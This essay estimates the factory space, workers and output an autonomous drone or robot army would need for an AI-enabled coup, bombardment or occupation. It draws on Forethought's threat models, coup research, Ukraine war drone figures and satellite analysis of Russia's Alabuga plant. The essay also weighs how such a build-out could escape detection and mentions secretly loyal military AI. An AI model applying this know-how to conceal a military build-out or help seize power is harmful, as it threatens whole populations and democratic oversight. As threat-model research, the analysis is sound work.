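# How Large a Factory Base an Autonomous Army Needs, and Whether It Could Be Hidden

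## What is being estimated, and why it is disputed

An autonomous army is a force of armed drones or robots directed by software, with few or no human soldiers. Its physical footprint is the floor space, electricity, materials, workers, money and time needed to build it. The size of that footprint matters because of an argument about coups. Soldiers can refuse orders, so anyone seizing a country by force has needed enough of them to cooperate. Machines that obey one person would remove that check, if that person could get enough of them before anyone intervened.

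### The secret build-out and the case against it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could allow a "rapid, secret build-out of military force". Their work was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They accept that building a serious military force is "inherently slow and visible", because it takes many people working for a long time, and a government would notice a private army and shut it down well before it became dangerous. But a single AI project might put more intellectual work into military research in months than the rest of the world manages in a decade. And once AI can do physical as well as cognitive work, AI systems could design the weapons and run the factories without human staff who might reveal the project.

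Davidson described a concealed version of it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A company that has moved from AI into robotics owns a few factories that are believed to make industrial robots but actually make large numbers of tiny military drones. He also described an open version, in which the company hides nothing for years. It invests in materials, energy, electronics and robotics, and the public approves because the economy is growing. Eventually its industrial base is so large that it could switch to making weapons within a few months. Davidson thinks the threat of switching might be enough on its own.

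Davidson and colleagues at Forethought chose the open version for their illustrative scenario. In it, a company has already raised trillions of dollars and covered the country with factories and general-purpose robots when the government tries to break it up. The chief executive orders an army of tiny drones only after that. In a footnote, they call a chief executive's direct attempt at a secret build-out "riskier and less plausible". They also consider a head of state or senior officer who abuses military procurement to assemble a personal guard. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the builder could even be a non-state actor starting from scratch.

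Sceptics reply that a small team can develop a weapon in secret, but that making tens of thousands of machines requires halls, power, deliveries of parts, storage and somewhere to test, even without any workers. Satellite images, customs records and suppliers' knowledge of what they have sold could all expose production on that scale. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, raised this objection, asking whether the government wouldn't see this coming. He suggested that events might move too fast for officials to react. Davidson agreed, and added that AI might go from being no use in weapons development to providing hundreds of millions of expert-level workers within a couple of years.

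A second answer to the sceptic is that the builder may not need to hide the factory. A drone or robot with innocent software looks much like one with hostile software. Davidson imagines the owner telling the government that the robots are general-purpose and the plant is ordinary industry. In that case, satellite images of the factory would reveal little about its purpose, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone works out that purpose in the months before the switch.

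In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson called it "basically unclear" whether exclusive access to powerful AI would suffice for a coup without loyal AI systems already deployed across the armed forces. He said a group of automated factories, perhaps under cover of a military research project, might be enough, but this scenario depends heavily on what extremely capable AI could achieve with "a relatively small amount of physical infrastructure". Figures from real plants can help estimate how small that infrastructure could be.

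The other military paths that Forethought describes are flawed command structures, secret loyalties trained into military AI, and the hacking of systems already in service. These turn the state's own machines against it and need no new factory, so an estimate of factory size is irrelevant to them.

### The machines

The coup literature describes the machines in little more detail than "tiny drones", which is too vague for an estimate. A machine that fits in a rucksack and one the size of a small aircraft do different jobs and need very different factories.

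An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap quadcopter that a pilot normally steers using video from its camera. It can carry an explosive charge of about a kilogram for anywhere from a few kilometres to tens of kilometres. Of the machines in production now, it is the closest to the drones in the Forethought scenario, though an autonomous army would have to replace the pilot with software.

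A long-range attack drone is a propeller or jet aircraft that flies hundreds of kilometres or more and destroys itself on its target. Examples include the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran, and the Ukrainian FP-1. These drones can be launched from one country to wreck a power station in another, but they cannot arrest officials or guard buildings.

A ground robot moves on wheels, tracks, or two or four legs, and can hold or patrol a place. A new ruler who wants to stay in power without human troops would need machines like these, because flying machines must land to recharge.

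How many of each a would-be ruler needs depends on whether the aim is to attack a capital by surprise, bombard a country or occupy one.

### The estimating formula

The arithmetic that leads from a force to a factory is short. Take the number of machines in the force, add the number the builder expects to lose, and divide by the months available for production. The result is the monthly output the factories must reach. Multiply it by the floor space that stands behind each unit of monthly output, and the answer is the size of the plant. Divide monthly output by what one worker turns out in a month, and the answer is the workforce. In symbols:

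- P = (F + L) / T
- A = P × s
- W = P / u

P is monthly output, F is the size of the force, L is expected losses and T is the number of months. A is floor space in square metres, and s is floor space divided by monthly output, so a plant of 20,000 square metres that makes 2,000 machines a month has an s of 10. W is the number of workers, and u is the number of machines made per worker per month.

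As an invented example, suppose somebody wants 8,000 drones and expects to lose another 2,000 to defects, crashes and tests. Suppose also that s is 5 square metres and u is 20 drones. The table gives the plant needed for each of three production periods.

| Months of production | Drones per month | Floor space (m²) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
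| 2 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 250 |

A shorter schedule requires a larger plant, so outsiders have less time to look for it but more to see. Total labour stays at 500 worker-months whatever the schedule. The materials needed also stay the same, because they equal the number of machines times the bill of materials, which lists the parts in one machine and their quantities. Ten thousand quadcopters with four motors each need 40,000 motors, whether the work takes two months or ten.

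The months in the formula are months of production at full rate. If someone has ten months in total and spends five of them fitting out the building and getting the production line running, the second row of the table applies.

Automation mainly affects u. If robots raise output per worker tenfold, the ten-month plant needs five people instead of fifty, and if they do all the work it needs none. Automation has less effect on floor space. A plant without people can run all 168 hours of the week, so at the same speed it could produce about 4.2 times as much from the same floor as a plant running a single 40-hour shift. The gain is smaller for the many busy factories that already run more than one shift. Further gains have to come from faster machines, a tighter layout or a simpler product. The Forethought argument is therefore stronger on witnesses than on buildings.

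The estimate can change a good deal depending on whether it assumes the plant buys its motors, batteries and circuit boards or makes them. A plant that buys them needs little more than assembly benches, so its s is low, but its purchases appear in other people's records. A plant that makes them all leaves a shorter paper trail but needs far more machinery and a bigger building to hold it. A fair estimate therefore cannot combine the small floor area of the first plant with the short paper trail of the second.

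### Noticing a factory and recognising it

Whether the factory base could be hidden depends on both its footprint and what outsiders can detect. The detection threshold is the size at which a given observer becomes likely to notice an activity, and recognise what it is, before it is complete. This threshold depends on the observer as well as the factory, so it will differ for an analyst with satellite images, a customs officer and an employee with moral objections.

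A similar question arises for AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size below which each method of policing an international AI agreement stops working. It reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

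In one respect, the comparison with data centres makes drone factories seem easier to find than they would be. Data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment, and few of them are large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 worldwide above 10 megawatts. A building where people or robots assemble small drones has no such obvious feature, and inspectors would have to pick it out from a much larger number of workshops and warehouses.

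Detecting a building is therefore a separate problem from knowing what it makes. A new factory of 25,000 square metres is easy to see from orbit, and its owner may have announced it in a press release, but its roof doesn't show whether it makes vacuum cleaners or weapons. The same problem arises underground, where some of the sensing methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* may be unable to tell a data centre from other construction.

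Records can reveal more than pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (15.7 million) to an owning company but had located only 15 per cent of them. Its search for locations covered only large sites. Someone who cannot find a factory may still be able to learn who has been buying the parts. AI chips are unusually easy to trace, though, because very few firms make them.

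Whoever recognizes the build-out must also be willing to act. If a head of state is running it, the country's own intelligence service may know about it and do nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised a milder case, in which a president leaves an allied company alone, and Davidson agreed that this would make the scenario more plausible. Any response would then depend on legislators, courts, journalists and foreign governments, most of which see less than an intelligence service does.

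### How far to trust the evidence

The estimate relies mostly on figures from working drone and robot plants, which vary in quality. Floor space is the most reliable, since anyone with a satellite image can measure a roof, although the roof may also cover offices or other products. Output figures are less reliable. A company courting investors has reason to overstate output, a government at war may overstate or conceal it, and announced capacity often means what a plant could make one day. Because s is floor space divided by output, any error in the output figure carries over into s. If a plant makes half of what its owner claims, the true s is twice the apparent one, and any given force would need a factory twice as large as estimated.

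Intelligence agencies have long tried to count other countries' weapons from outside. The CIA's declassified memorandum *Soviet Military Production, 1975-88* (1989) is unusually frank about how well they did. It covers more than 400 military systems and groups the estimates by how close analysts were confident they came to the true figure: within 10 per cent, within 10 to 25, within 25 to 40, or no confidence of being within 40. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency agreed on yearly figures for more than 80 per cent of the systems, but the analysts warned readers not to mistake this agreement for high confidence.

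The agencies' estimates could differ widely. For the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile aimed at Europe and Asia, the Defense Intelligence Agency put total production at 1,225, the CIA at 791 and the State Department's intelligence bureau at 799. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure was 55 per cent above the CIA's. It had worked backwards from the missiles it saw in development and deployment, then added its own assessment of how many the Soviet forces would want for reloading. Its total therefore rested partly on a guess about military planning, and the CIA memorandum cautions that the confidence bands do not measure anyone's ability to monitor a factory directly. The bands also concern weapons the agencies already knew about, so they are no guide to the harder task of finding a programme that nobody suspects.

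Customs records give precise weights, values and dates, but only for declared goods that crossed a border. They are good evidence that parts moved, but it is hard to tell from them what the parts were used for, since a shipment of small electric motors may be bound for toys.

The history of secret programmes bears most directly on concealment, but it is biased because historians can study only the programmes that became known. They can identify the traces that gave exposed programmes away, but they cannot tell from these cases what share of all secret programmes were exposed.

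Forecasts of what AI-run factories could do are the least secure of all. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought say their argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including AI able to run robots that match human labourers. No such factory has a production record. Estimates of how fast these factories might multiply, usually given as doubling times, are based on models and the growth of ordinary industries, and their errors compound. Over two years, a stock grows sixteenfold if it doubles every six months, but only fourfold if it doubles every twelve.

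## How large a force would be enough

The size of the force, F in the formula, depends on what its owner wants to do with it. A coup can be over in a day and has sometimes needed only a few thousand soldiers. A bombing campaign uses up weapons every night and can last for years. An occupying force has to be present in every town, so its size must be proportional to the population. Historical figures exist for all three, but every case relied heavily on human soldiers, which limits how well the figures apply to machines.

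### Seizing a capital

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025, Wiblin asked Davidson for the minimum set of robots that could stage a coup, and whether to picture millions of drones targeting individuals. Davidson said it could take "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones".

Davidson was reasoning from ordinary coups, in which plotters seize symbolic targets, arrest the politicians in power and stop other units from intervening, without having to defeat the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson added that the AI would also have to be very good at political strategy, so that it could build alliances and make the force look stronger than it was.

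He gave no calculation for the 10,000 figure. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so three battalions have 1,500 to 3,000, and 10,000 drones would be roughly three to seven per soldier. That is a reasonable order of magnitude. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, but they held the area for only a few days and lost for reasons that had little to do with the size of their force.

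In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why so few soldiers can be enough for a coup. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what they expect the others to do. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their own politics had mattered little and that they had backed the side that looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

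A simplified version of the officer's choice shows the mechanism. Suppose that resisting a coup that succeeds costs the officer b, and going along with a coup that fails costs c. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, going along is the safer course when

- p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

If the two losses are equal, the tipping point is one half. The formula does not include the officer's opinion of the plotters. Anything that pushes p past the tipping point for most officers at once will make the coup succeed, even if most of them would have preferred it to fail.

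This is why plotters try to seize the radio station, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have already won instead of explaining their cause. On AXRP, Davidson described another tactic from the book, in which the plotters gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win even if two-thirds of the army favoured the incumbent, because the incumbent's supporters do not know how many they are and asking is dangerous.

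The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general logic of Singh's theory but objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians. The Tokyo officers lost once the emperor ordered the army to put them down, since few soldiers would defy a ruler they thought divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and made their broadcast, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a coup in Singh's book that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, an outcome that looks more like the result of loyalty than of coordination.

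All these cases involve soldiers deciding whether to side with other soldiers. If the attackers were machines belonging to an outsider, the officer's choice would change, mostly to the attacker's disadvantage. When a general says on the radio that the army supports him, the troops in the street make the claim believable. Ten thousand drones over the capital would not be evidence of the army's support, so p would rise much less. Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often because generals have the connections to control what other officers hear. A company executive lacks those connections.

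An officer who had helped a private robot force attack the capital could also expect harsh treatment if it failed, so c would be high. The reward for joining the winner would be doubtful, because a ruler with an automated army would have little need for officers. If c were three times b, the officer would have to think the coup at least 75 per cent likely to succeed before going along with it. As Orbach summarises Singh, both sides in a coup belong to the same nation and want to avoid a civil war, so the losers usually surrender or run. Soldiers would have less reason to hold their fire against drones, because shooting one down kills nobody.

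Machines have some advantages over mutineers. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would not obey. An owner of drones that follow instructions would not have that worry, and Davidson argues that drones would fire on protesters when human soldiers would refuse. The attacker also needs only inaction from most of the army, which surprise and the loss of a few commanders might produce for some hours. If the president were conspiring with the company, the inaction might last much longer, because officers would have no lawful order to resist. But the machines would then no longer belong to an outsider, and Singh's logic would apply much as it does to an ordinary coup.

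On AXRP, Davidson suggested that 10 per cent of a country's military AI would be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a crisis. His example assumes this inaction, but an outsider would have to bring it about. The comparison with a few battalions therefore suggests that 10,000 drones could plausibly be enough for the opening hours of a coup, but it is weak evidence that they could beat an army that decided to fight.

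Drone use in Ukraine gives an idea of how long such a force would last if the army did fight. *Game of drones*, published by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month but uses only several hundred. Ten thousand would meet the needs of one brigade for four months, or of ten brigades for twelve days. It also estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and jamming. At that rate, 10,000 single-use drones would destroy between 2,000 and 4,000 targets. A surprise attack on an unprepared city would probably do better, especially if the drones steered themselves and needed no radio link that could be jammed.

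Guarding a place with drones uses up more of them than attacking it. If each drone can fly for 20 minutes and flies once, 10,000 drones provide about 3,300 hours of flight, enough to keep about 139 in the air for one day. Recharging would extend that time, but only if the owner controlled a safe place to do it.

The seizure case is a surprise attack on one capital by a force of 10,000 small armed drones built in advance. The number is Davidson's, unchanged, with no reserve added for a second attempt.

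### Bombarding a country

Someone who could not take the capital by surprise might try to bombard the government into giving in. Russia has been trying this against Ukraine with long-range attack drones, alongside missiles and an invading army. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reports an average of 181 drones a day in June 2025 and 203 in July, with a peak of 728 in one day. The average fell to 75 in early August. *From Russia With Metal Wings*, published by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, cites the same institute for a 2025 total of at least 54,538 drones, or about 4,500 a month.

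Many of these drones were decoys, which Russia launches to distract and exhaust air defences. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Igor Anokhin, 2026) classed only 3,065 of that month's 5,131 drones as strike drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reported a new peak in April 2026. The most recent monthly count is in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* by Owl Insight (2026), an independent analyst who thinks few of November's drones were decoys.

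| Month | Drones launched | Strike drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 5,400 | not separated | Institute for Science and International Security |
| July 2025 | about 6,300 | not separated | Institute for Science and International Security |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | Institute for Science and International Security |
| October 2026 | 5,984 | not separated | Owl Insight |
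| November 2026 | 6,421 | not separated | Owl Insight |

Ukraine reported shooting down 5,284 of the November drones, or 82 per cent. It shot down 2,062 of the 2,809 jet-powered drones, or 73 per cent, and 89 per cent of the rest, which were mostly propeller-driven. Russia therefore launched nearly four jet drones for each one that got through, and more than nine of the others. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Tania Myronyshena, 2026) reported a mid-month warning from the Ukrainian prime minister. Russia launched less than half that number, so wartime forecasts need as much caution as wartime production claims.

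Interception determines how many drones an attacker has to build. If i is the share that the defenders shoot down and f is the share of the remainder that crash, miss or fail to explode, then landing H effective hits takes N launches:

- N = H / ((1 − i) × (1 − f))

The table shows the launches needed for 1,000 hits, first with no other failures and then with an assumed failure rate of 20 per cent.

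| Interception rate | Launches, no other failures | Launches, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 3,333 | 4,167 |
| 82% | 5,556 | 6,944 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 95% | 20,000 | 25,000 |

If the defenders stop 90 per cent of the drones instead of 82 per cent, the attacker needs almost twice as many drones and a factory almost twice as large. At 95 per cent, both double again.

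Damage can rise even when interception improves, because the attacker can choose targets more carefully or send different weapons. In January 2026, the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung observed that Russian missiles were doing more extensive damage than before despite improved interception rates. *The Geography of Coercion*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS analyses damage reports from 2023 to early 2026, also finds a sharp increase in damage. It describes the campaign as an attempt to wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, repair, govern and negotiate, with the damage concentrated near the front, in the south, in major cities and around industry, energy and ports.

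Ukraine has not capitulated. Russia was still bombarding it in late November 2026, when Euronews' *At least three killed in Russia's missile and drone barrage on Ukraine* (2026) reported another large attack.

Ukraine's endurance fits what the political scientist Robert Pape found in *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns across the twentieth century. Pape distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians in the hope that their government will give in, from denial, which persuades a government that its military plans cannot succeed. Punishment with conventional weapons rarely worked, because modern populations put up with a great deal and bombing tended to turn them against the attacker more than against their own leaders. Denial worked more often, but it usually requires an army that can take advantage of the damage, which a usurper with only long-range drones would not have.

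Russia is also under heavy bombardment. Its defence ministry says it shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first eleven months of 2026, according to a tally in the Moscow daily Kommersant (*В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов*, 2026). That averages about 11,000 a month, with a record of 19,000 in October. Owl Insight considers the ministry's figures almost certainly heavily manipulated, but even half the claimed number would be about 5,500 drones a month, not counting those that got through. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) estimates that November's attacks affected about 60 per cent of Russia's oil refining capacity. Russia has kept fighting too, though it is a very large country with nuclear weapons and may be a poor guide to how a small one would react.

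Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, is more optimistic about what threats to use armed drones can achieve. *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, from Stanford News, describes her survey of 259 foreign military officers who studied at American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. Zegart argues that in a long conflict a cheap threat may be more convincing than a costly one, because the attacker can afford to keep carrying it out. Strategists have often assumed that a costly threat, such as sending troops, is the most convincing because it shows resolve. Zegart's argument fits Davidson's idea that an industrial company might only have to threaten to switch to weapons.

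However, Zegart's argument is about states with armed drones facing states without them, and she had in mind future unmanned fighter jets, not quadcopters or the drones in service at the time. She also expects opponents to develop countermeasures. And a government can believe a threat completely and still refuse to comply. After several years of attacks, Ukrainians have no reason to doubt that Russia will launch more drones, yet Ukraine has not given in to Russia's demands.

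In the bombardment case, the attacker launches 5,000 long-range attack drones a month for a year, or 60,000 in all. If all of them carry warheads, that is more strike drones a month than Russia launched at its peak in April 2026. About 900 a month would get through defences as good as Ukraine's were in November, and 2,500 would get through defences that stopped only half. A small country with few air defences might give in, but the record suggests that 60,000 would be too few against a state that defends itself as well as Ukraine does.

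### Occupying a country

A usurper who had taken the capital would still have to control the rest of the country. Military planners estimate how large a force this takes with a rule of thumb that goes back to James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the size of the population. Quinlivan argued that the force required depends on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of insurgents, because most of the force has to protect people where they live and cut off any support they might give the insurgents.

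The force ratios in Quinlivan's cases vary widely. After the Second World War, the United States policed most of its zone of Germany with 2.2 constables per 1,000 people, because the population had stopped resisting. India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab during the Sikh insurgency. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952, and about the same in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that raising enough forces was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

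In 2006, the US Army and Marine Corps turned the upper end of that range into a standard when their counterinsurgency manual set a minimum of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The evidence for that minimum was thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) notes that Quinlivan's conclusions rested on only 13 cases, and John McGrath's *Troop Density*, a study for the US Army, traced the figure to questionable assumptions.

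*Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon, tested the rule on 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. It fitted a logistic curve that puts the probability of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and 75 per cent with 40. If the curve has the usual form, the manual's minimum of 20 per 1,000 gives a chance of about 55 per cent.

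The result depends on some generous choices. Kneece and colleagues counted only people living where the fighting took place, which raises the troop density, and counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents had not won militarily. Most other researchers used the whole country's population and included political outcomes. Even by Kneece and colleagues' generous definition of success, three campaigns with more than 50 troops per 1,000 residents ended in defeat.

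Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, challenged the ratio more broadly in *Security Studies* in 2011, using data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that denser forces did somewhat better on average, but he found no threshold at 20 per 1,000 or any other level. Shawn Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reports that recent studies generally agree that more troops help. The ratio is therefore useful for judging scale, but not as a cutoff between failure and success.

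For a country of 10 million people, the various ratios give very different forces.

| Security personnel per 1,000 | Precedent or estimate | Force for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | US zone of Germany after the war | 22,000 |
| 5.7 | Punjab insurgency | 57,000 |
| 16 | 50% chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 160,000 |
| 20 | Malaya and Northern Ireland | 200,000 |
| 40 | 75% chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 400,000 |

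The low figures assume that most people accept the new government, or at least do not fight it. The high figures include a good deal of local help. In Malaya, police and special constables made up about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel. A usurper who could rely on the existing police would need fewer machines, but would again depend on people who can refuse orders.

Holding the capital alone would take a large force. Quinlivan thought an intervening force had to control the capital quickly or lose its credibility. At 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, a capital of two million people would need 40,000 personnel to stay in place, four times the number of drones in the seizure case.

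These ratios are for human soldiers, and nobody knows how many robots would do the same work. Robots can work longer hours. If a soldier is on duty for 60 hours a week and a robot for 120, one robot covers the hours of two soldiers. Soldiers also need time at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that an army with a fifth of its troops deployed on six-month tours could give each soldier two years between tours. At that rate, keeping 200,000 soldiers in place takes an army of a million. Robots need no leave, although some will always be under repair.

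On the other hand, much of the work of an occupation consists of questioning people, searching homes and deciding who is dangerous. The war in Ukraine offers only limited evidence about machines doing this work. OSW cites Ukrainian military sources who say that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that used to need dozens of soldiers in trenches. But operators at the front can treat almost anyone who approaches as an enemy, which police in a city cannot do. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* has reported an example closer to police work, from January 2026, in which a ground robot armed with a machine gun took prisoners.

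Surveillance might reduce the number of robots on the streets, but it could increase the total number of machines needed. Davidson has imagined a million drones that follow individuals and make sure they are working. In a country of 10 million, that is one drone for every ten people, or five times as many machines as the 20-per-1,000 ratio requires.

The occupation case uses that ratio and counts one robot as one soldier, which gives 200,000 ground robots for a country of 10 million. If each robot could do the work of two soldiers, 100,000 would be enough, and if it took two robots to replace one soldier, the force would need 400,000. Production would have to continue after the takeover to replace robots that wore out or that opponents destroyed. If a force of 200,000 lost 2 per cent of its robots a month, factories would have to build 4,000 replacements a month, or 48,000 a year.

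## Large attack-drone factories: floor space, workers and output

Russia's long-range drone campaign depends mainly on one plant in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, an industrial park near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The plant makes the Geran-2, or Shahed-136, along with newer models and decoys. Satellite images and leaked documents show it in unusual detail, so it is the best source for s in the formula, the floor space needed per monthly unit, for drones of this size.

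### The size of the Yelabuga plant

CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) follows the plant's growth in satellite images from 2021 to February 2026. The factory began as two buildings of 38,000 square metres each, where CSIS thinks all final assembly takes place. The plant added two more beside them in 2024, of about 22,300 and 19,300 square metres, and extended its security wall around them in early 2025. The four buildings cover 117,600 square metres. CSIS gives the plant's reported output as more than 5,500 drones a month, so s is about 21 square metres for each drone built per month.

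CSIS also measured the wider complex, which has 17 facilities with up to 116 buildings and covers 2.82 square kilometres. Dividing that area by the same output gives about 510 square metres for each drone made per month, 24 times the earlier figure.

Much of the extra area is not used for making drones, including dormitories, roads, storage yards and a car park of 43,000 square metres. Some plots may have been unrelated to drones for years. Two large buildings east of the factory have stood since 2019, but CSIS found no specific sign of drone work at them until late 2024. It did not think it more likely than not that the buildings played a significant part until November 2025, when workers began putting anti-drone netting over the roofs.

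Some of the area outside the four main buildings still belongs in the estimate. Covered walkways connect the factory to five nearby facilities with a combined area of 205,700 square metres. CSIS thinks the facilities around the factory are probably used to train workers and make parts such as engines and guidance systems. Albright and Faragasso (2024) also found in *Imagery Update* that the number of facilities making components had increased.

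Adding the five facilities brings the total to 323,300 square metres, or 59 square metres for each drone produced per month. One of them, a group of four warehouses whose exteriors had only just been finished in February 2026, probably added nothing to the reported output. Without it, the figure is 46. For a plant that makes many of its own parts, 46 is a better guide than 21, but even the whole complex is not self-sufficient. Seltzer and Caves (2024) report in *Alabuga Drone Plant* that three state-controlled companies elsewhere in Russia supply the warheads and that the plant still imports most of its electronics.

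All these figures are for building area as seen from above, which may not equal floor area. A second storey or a mezzanine would add floor space that satellite images don't show, and other tenants would reduce the space available for Gerans. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) reports that a company called Albatross used 2,500 square metres of one 40,000-square-metre building to make reconnaissance drones. That is about 6 per cent of the building, so ignoring it causes a small error compared with the uncertainty about output.

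### How many drones it makes

CSIS does not give a source for the figure of 5,500 and warns that images alone cannot confirm production rates. Il Post's *La fabbrica di droni russa che sta cambiando la guerra* (2026) compares the figure with a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate of 3,000 a month. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* report higher figures from Ukrainian intelligence about Russian plans, the first for all of 2026 and the second for August.

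| Drones per month | What the figure covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Yelabuga's output, mostly Gerans | Ukrainian intelligence |
| More than 5,500 | Yelabuga's output | Unnamed reports, repeated by CSIS |
| 5,000, plus about 4,200 decoys | Russia's plan for 2026, monthly average | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Up to 11,000 | Russia's plan for August 2026, various models | Ukrainian intelligence |

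Decoys might explain the gap between the first two figures. They make up 50,000 of the 110,000 drones planned for 2026. If the 5,500 included the same share of decoys, 3,000 of them would be attack drones. The exact match is partly luck, because nobody outside the plant knows what the 5,500 includes.

A statement by the plant's director, Timur Shagivaleev, also points to about 3,000 drones a month. In July 2025 he said on Russian television that the plant was making nine times as many drones as originally planned, according to a CNN report carried by RNZ (2025). He did not say which plan he meant, but if it was the original target of 310 a month given by Euromaidan Press (2025), output was about 2,800 a month. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) gives a much larger version of his claim, that the plant is on track to make nine times as many drones as in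 2024.

Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, discuss a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the plant could provide 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. If both figures refer to the same increase, the starting point was about 36,000 drones a year, or 3,000 a month.

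Launches provide another check on output, since Russia cannot keep launching more drones than it makes or buys. It launched 4,335 strike drones in April 2026, more than a plant making 3,000 a month could supply alone. But Russia may have drawn on stocks, and Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components* notes that a plant in Izhevsk also makes Shahed-type drones. It seems doubtful that Russia actually made the 11,000 drones planned for August. If it had, it would have had to store thousands of them, since it launched only about 6,000 a month in October and November.

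A range of 3,000 to 5,500 therefore seems reasonable, and the lower end is more likely to describe attack drones alone. The table shows how this range affects s.

| Area counted | Square metres | s at 5,500 a month | s at 3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main buildings | 117,600 | 21 | 39 |
| Main buildings and five linked facilities | 323,300 | 59 | 108 |
| Whole complex | 2,820,000 | 510 | 940 |

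Satellite images can show that a plant is busy without showing how much it makes. Albright, Burkhard and Cheng's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory* describes a November 2023 image that shows a car park about two-thirds full and thick snow on every roof in view except those of the two drone buildings. Heat from inside had probably melted the snow there. That is good evidence of work in progress, but the roofs would have looked much the same at half or twice the output.

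Leaked documents can include floor plans and staffing targets, which satellite images don't show, but they mostly record intentions. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Press Herald, drew on papers from an employee who opposed the war, which described a contract for 6,000 drones by September 2025. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security studied the papers in 2023 and thought the plant was unlikely to meet that deadline. By April 2024, according to Seltzer and Caves, the institute had raised its estimate of deliveries to about 4,500 and thought the plant was working at twice the contract rate.

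The plant's own publicity is even weaker evidence. The same employee told the Post that in the early days, when staff were assembling Iranian kits on the floor of a nearly empty warehouse, managers bought tables and staged photographs of assembly work for the Defence Ministry. Senior officials spent a week retaking the pictures.

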